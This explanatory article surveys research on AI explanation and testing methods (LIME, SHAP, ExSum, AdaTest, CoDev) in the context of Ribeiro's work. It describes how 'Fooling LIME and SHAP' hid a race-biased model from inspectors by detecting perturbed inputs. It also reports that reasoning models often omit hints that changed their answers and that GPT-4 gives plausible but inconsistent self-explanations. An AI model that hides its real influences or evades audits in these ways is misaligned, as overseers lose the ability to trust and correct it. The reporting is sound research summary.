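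The study has limits. The participants were crowd workers doing everyday tasks, so the results may not carry over to doctors or judges. They also saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which could have made them more likely to agree with it. The study measured only accuracy, although some participants said the highlights helped them read faster.

### What later studies found

Later evidence supports the finding that explanations add little accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of decisions with a right and a wrong answer. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, a moderate gain, but better than people who had AI advice alone by only 0.09. On the 2021 beer reviews, the smaller gain would be about half a percentage point.

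Even 0.09 may be too high, because the estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant when Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias. Dropping any single study from the full set left the estimate between 0.08 and 0.10, so no one experiment accounts for the result. But the analysis measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while people accept more good advice and more bad advice.

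In an experiment from November 2026, reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. An AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people accepted from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

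This supports most of the 2021 finding. Explanations made people accept more advice and didn't help them spot mistakes, though the experiment didn't clearly show that explanations made them worse at it. Accuracy rose by two to four percentage points because the AI was right three times out of four, so agreeing with it more often usually helped. But the four groups were right only 62% to 67% of the time, and would have reached 75% by accepting every recommendation.

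Showing people more of the AI's working did harm in one case. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict rejected 41.9% of its wrong advice. Those who also saw the verdicts it had reached from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone rejected 35.8%. Mishra and colleagues found that people treated agreement between these two verdicts as a sign that the advice was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate whether it was.

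Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, are more hopeful. They reanalysed 74 studies, comparing each human–AI team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In studies with explanations, teams tended to do better than this baseline if people were told the right answer after each decision (by 0.30 standard deviations, though the estimate was uncertain), and worse if they weren't (by 0.31). Feedback could plausibly teach people when to believe an explanation. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

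The 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues fits this pattern. They told people after every answer whether they were right, and teams of a person and an AI did better than either alone. But this was also true of teams that saw only the AI's confidence, so the study doesn't show that explanations were responsible.

### Do explanations identify what the model uses?

An explanation can also mislead people by being wrong about the model. This is hard to check because researchers seldom know which features a large network uses. To get around this, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) altered the data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* so that a model could succeed only by using features they had chosen.

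In one test, they took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that nothing about the bird could predict the label. They then changed part of every image with one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area, and left the other images alone. A network that ignored the change would be right about half the time, so one that was right more than 95% of the time had to be relying almost entirely on the changed area.

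They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70 passed 95%. For those, they measured how much of each explanation fell in the right place:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the changed area ÷ Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

Here sᵢ is the weight the explanation gives to pixel i. A faithful explanation should score close to 100%. An explanation that spread its weight at random would score about the percentage of the image that was changed.

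The researchers tested five methods, including LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides credit among features using a rule from game theory. None consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the changed area covered 40% of the image. Random weights would have scored 40%. Most methods also failed to give the changed area clearly more weight as a network learned to rely on it.

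Explanations were often worse at showing that a network had relied on a feature's absence than on its presence. If a watermark appears only on images with one label, its absence is good evidence for the other label. LIME can test the effect of covering up a watermark, but it can't easily add one to an image that has none.

Results on text were mixed. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained a network that uses attention, which assigns each word a weight for how much it contributes to the network's reading of the text. Some researchers treat these weights as explanations. The network predicted the labels with more than 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. Yet articles made up 7.9% of the words and received just 8.6% of the attention,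 so a reader would have had little chance of noticing that the network relied on them.

Rationale models, which first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better and usually picked out the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review carried information, the models often also selected useless articles from the other half. This matters for Rudin's case for readable models, because even a model that has to show which words it used can show irrelevant ones too.

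Zhou and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on using explanations to find spurious correlations, which was the purpose of the husky experiment. They recommended testing any explanation method on a model with a known fault before using it. Their results are less encouraging than those of LIME's 2016 test on far simpler models. But the study had no human participants, and a person might notice a watermark even if only half of an explanation's weight fell on it.

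Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could hide a biased model from an inspector. Ribeiro wasn't involved, but his LIME co-author Sameer Singh was. LIME and SHAP rely on altered inputs that often look unlike real cases. A dishonest developer can train a program to recognise these inputs, then use the biased model for real people and a harmless one for any input the program flags as altered. The researchers built models that judged real defendants by race alone but produced explanations that looked innocuous.

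This is a serious objection to using LIME to inspect a company that has something to hide. It matters much less to developers looking for faults in their own models, since they have no reason to deceive themselves. Other researchers have since tried to block such attacks, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

### From one explanation to a whole model

Even an accurate explanation describes only one prediction, but people tend to draw wider conclusions from it. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) measured how often those conclusions are right.

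Their example is a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a weight of 0.48, on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words always push the model hard towards a positive verdict. The researchers tested this with the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" has a weight of at least 0.48. The rule was right for 3.1% of the words it covered. To make it right 90% of the time, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, so it showed little more than that positive words rarely count against a review.

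The researchers score such rules in three ways. Coverage is the share of all words to which a rule applies. Validity is the share of those words whose weights fall in the range the rule predicts. Sharpness is the chance that the weight of a randomly chosen word would fall outside that range, so narrower ranges score higher. Researchers can always raise a rule's validity by widening its range, but this lowers its sharpness, so a claim about a model needs both.

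Looking at more explanations helped less than one might expect. The researchers tried several ways of drawing conclusions from ten explanations, but only one produced a rule with more than 80% validity, and only for one kind of word. They also chose examples using the selection method from SP-LIME, Ribeiro's 2016 tool for judging a whole model. This method found a wider variety of words but neglected common ones, so the resulting rules were generally less valid than those from random examples.

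The researchers then spent about three hours writing nine rules that together covered every word. The rules had 89.4% validity on new reviews, but their ranges were so wide that weights picked at random would have fallen inside them about three quarters of the time. The work was still useful because it showed that common words such as "the" and "of" had more influence than expected, apparently because the model rated ungrammatical sentences as more negative.

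*ExSum* suggests that poor understanding of explanations may be a major reason for disappointing results like those of the 2021 study. Its experiments make this plausible, but they didn't test whether people who understood explanations better made better decisions.

### Finding faults by removing objects

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) had more success with a method that doesn't require people to generalise from single explanations. It studied a model that names the objects in photographs. The model recognised 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture but only 41.2% when nobody was. To test how much the model relied on the people, the researchers covered them up in pictures that also contained a racket. The model's answer about the racket changed 63% of the time.

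They ran the same check on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 pairs where hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. Some of these patterns would be hard to guess, such as the model treating a cat as evidence that there was no tie. A user can look at each number and decide whether the pattern is a fault.

To fix the faults, the researchers made new training pictures by removing or adding objects. For tennis rackets, they aimed to make people no more common in pictures with a racket than in pictures without one. They then retrained the last layer of the model. Across the 29 patterns, the gap in recognition between pictures with and without the misleading object shrank by 14.2% on average, and a similar gap in false alarms by 28.1%. Average precision, a score out of 100 for how well the model ranks pictures that contain an object above those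 that don't, rose from 46.2 to 47.3 in tests where the misleading objects were no longer useful clues. On the original pictures, it fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7.

Those gains are small, but the method did much better on a simpler task. A model for telling runways from streets relied heavily on aeroplanes. Retraining raised its average precision from 48.9 to 83.2 on a test where aeroplanes were no longer a useful clue.

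This is good evidence that measuring what a model responds to can help people find and reduce faults, but weaker evidence that explanations like LIME's can. Plumb and colleagues criticise methods that make users look at one image at a time and guess at a pattern, and they give an example in which a heat map wrongly suggests that the person holding the racket doesn't affect the model's prediction. Their own check is closer to a CheckList invariance test, run on thousands of pairs of objects. In its main form, it works only if someone has outlined every object in the pictures, so it can't detect faults involving anything nobody has marked.

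## How did large language models change his approach to testing and explanation?

People still had to think of the tests for CheckList. The effort and creativity this required were the biggest barriers to using it, according to the abstract of Ribeiro's later NLP Summit talk, *Adaptive Testing of NLP models*. Large language models offered a way to reduce both, because they can take a few examples and write many more of the same kind.

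In *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (2022), Ribeiro and Lundberg used a large language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to write tests for other models, a method they called AdaTest. Scott Lundberg, a colleague at Microsoft Research, had been first author of the paper that introduced SHAP, so the researchers who had led the work on LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known explanation methods, were now working together on testing. Microsoft's post about the project, *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* (2022), described the benefit as letting people "better understand and control" their AI systems, which was much the same as what Ribeiro had wanted from LIME.

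### How AdaTest works

An AdaTest test pairs an input with an expectation, for example that a sentiment model shouldn't rate "I am an Asian man" as negative. The user starts with a few tests on one topic. AdaTest puts about seven of them into a prompt for GPT-3, which typically writes 25 to 150 more. AdaTest then runs the new tests on the model being tested and ranks them by how badly the model fails, which in this example means how confidently it rates the sentence as negative.

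The user looks at only the top few suggestions, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics. Accepted tests go into the next prompt, usually with the worst failures last, where they influence GPT-3 most, so each round moves towards inputs that the model being tested gets wrong. In one session, that model gave "This is not good" no chance of being positive. The user kept accepting suggestions that scored a little higher and soon reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with a confidence of 0.94.

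GPT-3 can't do this alone, because many of the tests it generates are bad. For example, the user rejected a generated test in which "I'm tired of being silenced" shouldn't count as negative.

Ribeiro and Lundberg began another session with sentences about identity from CheckList tests that the commercial models had passed in 2020. After one round, they found that Microsoft's model rated "I am a racial minority" as negative. This result justified the CheckList paper's warning not to read too much into those passes.

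Once users have found enough failures, they fix the model, usually by training it further on the tests. They then search again, because a fix can go too far. After training on neutral sentences about immigration, one model started to rate "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral too. The user added sentences like that one and retrained the model.

### How much faster did people find failures?

Ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing tried both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Someone found fewer with AdaTest only once, and the difference was a single test.

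The fivefold figure probably overstates the advantage in finding separate faults. The researchers removed near-duplicates, but they counted failing tests, and AdaTest is designed to produce variations on a failure it has already found. Eight minutes is also a short time to use CheckList, since participants in its own study had two hours. But variations can matter. Microsoft's model correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but rated "I really like this place" as neutral, and few people would think to test both.

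In a second study, 24 Americans with no technical background looked for acceptable political comments that a moderation model would wrongly flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler interface where they typed their own. Everyone used the simpler interface first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, but the researchers estimated that it could account for at most a 2.5-fold increase.

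Half of these people were progressive and half conservative, and each also wrote comments on behalf of the other side. Reviewers from that side were only half as likely to say they might post those comments. GPT-3 made tests easier to write, but testing still needed people from the groups a model affects.

### Did the repairs break anything else?

Ribeiro and Lundberg then tried to repair two models, one that detected duplicate questions and one that judged sentiment. For each model, they chose six CheckList topics with high failure rates. They retrained each model either on 50 CheckList examples per topic or on a similar number of AdaTest tests, gathered over about three or four rounds of searching and fixing.

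AdaTest's repairs nearly always fixed the chosen topics, and some others, without breaking any topic the model had previously passed. CheckList's examples often broke other topics. AdaTest's examples did too when the researchers stopped after one round, which suggests that repeated searching mattered more than having GPT-3 write the examples.

They also measured accuracy on ordinary data and on harder data from other sources, after repairing all six topics.

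| Test data | Before | CheckList repair | AdaTest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, harder | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, harder | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

AdaTest lowered the models' scores by up to one point on ordinary data and raised them by five to nine points on the harder data. This is better evidence than the 2018 retraining results, because in 2018 the researchers tested the models with the same rules they had used to retrain them.

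A product team got similar results. It was building a model to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used CheckList and written extra training data with GPT-3. One member then spent about three hours repairing the model with AdaTest. On two new datasets, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed tasks and false alarms, rose to 77.3 and 76.5, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the team's earlier repair.

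Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledged that AdaTest might have introduced faults that none of their tests caught. The next year, Khani and Ribeiro (2023) showed in *Collaborative Development of NLP models* that the repairs were incomplete. They went back to the six topics that AdaTest had "fixed" in the duplicate-question model and quickly found about five more kinds of fault in each.

### Other ways to correct a model

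Khani and Ribeiro's method, CoDev, lets several people teach one model different rules without undoing each other's work. For each rule, it trains a small model on the user's examples. GPT-3 then writes sentences, and the user labels the ones where the small model and the main model disagree. Each label corrects whichever model was wrong.

CoDev assumes that a complicated model behaves more simply within a small region, and the paper cites LIME and SHAP in support. But LIME uses a simple model to describe the black box, while CoDev fits one to the user's answers and uses it to find where the black box is wrong.

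In the main comparison with AdaTest, Khani and Ribeiro taught a model one rule and then a second that might conflict with it. They examined 50 sentences about the first rule on which the model had changed its answer. The model went from right to wrong on 24 of them with AdaTest's data and on 7 with CoDev's. Neither figure is an overall error rate, because the sample included only changed answers.

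Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, a team that included Ribeiro and Lundberg, let developers correct a model by writing a sentence such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The patched model computes

new output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + [1 − g(x, c)] · f(x)

Here x is the review, c is the condition in the patch and q is its consequence. f(x) is the original prediction, I(x, q) is a prediction that accounts for the consequence, and g(x, c) is the estimated probability that the condition holds. g should be close to 1 for "The tacos were the bomb", so the patch is applied, and close to 0 for "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant", so the original prediction is kept.

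In this case a person explains something to the model instead of the reverse. The researchers needed up to 100 labelled examples to match the improvement from one to seven patches. However, they wrote the patches after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors, so a person still had to find the fault.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended this kind of interactive testing to images. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) argued that AdaTest relied on people to know where to start and then took too much control away from them. Their version, AdaTest++, lets users ask for tests in plain words, such as "Write sentences about friendship", and offers reusable requests based on how six researchers in algorithmic harm approached testing.

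Six people at a technology company then used AdaTest++ for half an hour each and together found failures on 26 topics. One found that Microsoft's sentiment model rated "He was born into a poor family" as negative and the same sentence about a wealthy family as positive. The study shows that AdaTest++ was usable, but not that it was better than the original AdaTest, which nobody in the study used.

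*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of 71 auditors, supports the concern about control. Help from AI broadened what people explored and made their attacks on a model succeed more often, but it also influenced which attacks they tried later and made them rely more on the AI's own assessments and reports. People may therefore defer to an AI that helps them test much as they defer to one that gives them advice.

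### Testing answers that have no single right version

Ribeiro's own thinking in this period is clearest in a 2023 blog post he wrote with Lundberg, *Testing Language Models (and Prompts) Like We Test Software*. They criticise CheckList for assuming that developers know what people will use a model for, which they call "a terrible assumption" in hindsight. In their experience, developers start with only a vague idea and often discover by writing tests that their definitions are wrong or that they are building the wrong tool. They don't make the same criticism of explanations, or discuss LIME.

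Chatbots also raised a problem that mostly didn't come up with CheckList. A sentiment model has only a few possible outputs, but there are many good ways to shorten an email. Ribeiro and Lundberg therefore tested properties that any good answer should have. A shortened email should be shorter than the original, which a program can check, and should keep the important information, which they asked ChatGPT to judge.

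They let ChatGPT judge its own work, arguing that checking one property of a finished text is easier than writing a text that has every property at once. In their example, ChatGPT didn't always obey an instruction to start with an adverb, but it could tell when it had failed. Checking isn't always easier, though. GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell which of two models had solved a quadratic equation correctly, even when it could solve the equation itself. They therefore wanted a judge that is almost always right when it reports a failure, even if it misses some, because developers can't use a test if they don't trust the failures it reports.

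They demonstrated the approach on an email assistant built with ChatGPT. Half of their 60 test emails came from ChatGPT, and the other half came from a collection of real emails from Enron, the American energy company.

| Instruction to the assistant | Property tested | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Politely decline | The reply is a polite refusal | 53.3% |
| Shorten the email | The important information is still there | 8.3% |
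| List the action items, asked in two ways | Both lists have the same meaning | 16.7% |

In most cases where the assistant failed to decline politely, it hadn't written a reply at all, rather than writing a rude one. The politeness test had revealed a more basic fault, which the researchers thought a better prompt could fix.

The email assistant seemed to shorten emails well, failing on about five of 60. Ribeiro and Lundberg showed ChatGPT some of those failures, asked it what they had in common, and told it to write 20 more emails that would cause the same problem. ChatGPT suggested a pattern and wrote new emails to fit it. The assistant lost important information in 23.5% of these new emails.

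Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledged that the numbers are too small to show that ChatGPT had found a real pattern. But they didn't need its explanation to be true, because they could see how the assistant did on the new emails "whether that hypothesis is right or wrong".

A wrong LIME explanation can mislead a doctor who acts on it. In the email example, the developer uses the explanation only to decide where to look, then checks the assistant's results on new emails to find out whether there is a problem. If the explanation is wrong, the developer may run some useless tests, or misunderstand the fault and fix the wrong thing, which is one reason to test again after a repair.

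### When a model explains itself

Language models can also explain their own answers in fluent prose. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), a study of an early version of GPT-4, has a section on this ability. Ribeiro was one of the paper's 14 authors, so the section can't be treated as his personal view.

Bubeck and colleagues call an explanation "output-consistent" if it gives a plausible account of how the model got from a given input to its output. They call it "process-consistent" if it also lets people predict what the model will do with other inputs. GPT-4 was very good at giving output-consistent explanations, even when its answer was wrong, but its explanations often weren't process-consistent.

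Their example was translation into Portuguese, where many words for professions have a masculine and a feminine form. GPT-4 gave a sensible explanation of how it had chosen the gender and illustrated it with four professions. When the researchers had it translate sentences about those professions, only three of the four translations matched the explanation.

The choice of gender for a word like "teacher" is partly arbitrary, and Bubeck and colleagues argued that a description detailed enough to predict every case would be of little use as an explanation. Rudin had made a similar point about post-hoc explanations in general. Bubeck and colleagues still thought that a merely plausible explanation could teach people something about the task. They recommended testing the explanation on other inputs to find out whether it described the model, and suggested that GPT-4 could help write the tests.

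Ribeiro had used nearly the same standard in 2018, when he asked students to predict a model's answers after seeing an anchor. But an anchor comes from running the model on many altered inputs, while GPT-4 can write a convincing explanation that no one has checked against any other input.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note saying that a professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was there, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

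This is strong evidence that written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, but weaker evidence that the rest of the reasoning is false. Models may be less able to leave things out on problems they can't solve without writing down the steps. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the percentages may be different now.

### His work since 2024

The online bibliography *Marco Túlio Ribeiro* lists no papers from 2024 and only one from 2025, the June study of medical diagnosis by Nori and colleagues. Ribeiro and Lundberg are among the six authors credited with equal contributions.

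The study turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. A doctor or an AI system reads a short summary, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case provides only the information requested. The researchers score the accuracy of the diagnosis and the cost of reaching it. Another language model judges whether each diagnosis is right. Doctors independently graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with that model on five.

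Ribeiro doesn't appear to have said anything publicly about explanations between 2024 and 2026, so his 2023 post with Lundberg is the most recent direct evidence of how he thinks people should examine a model.
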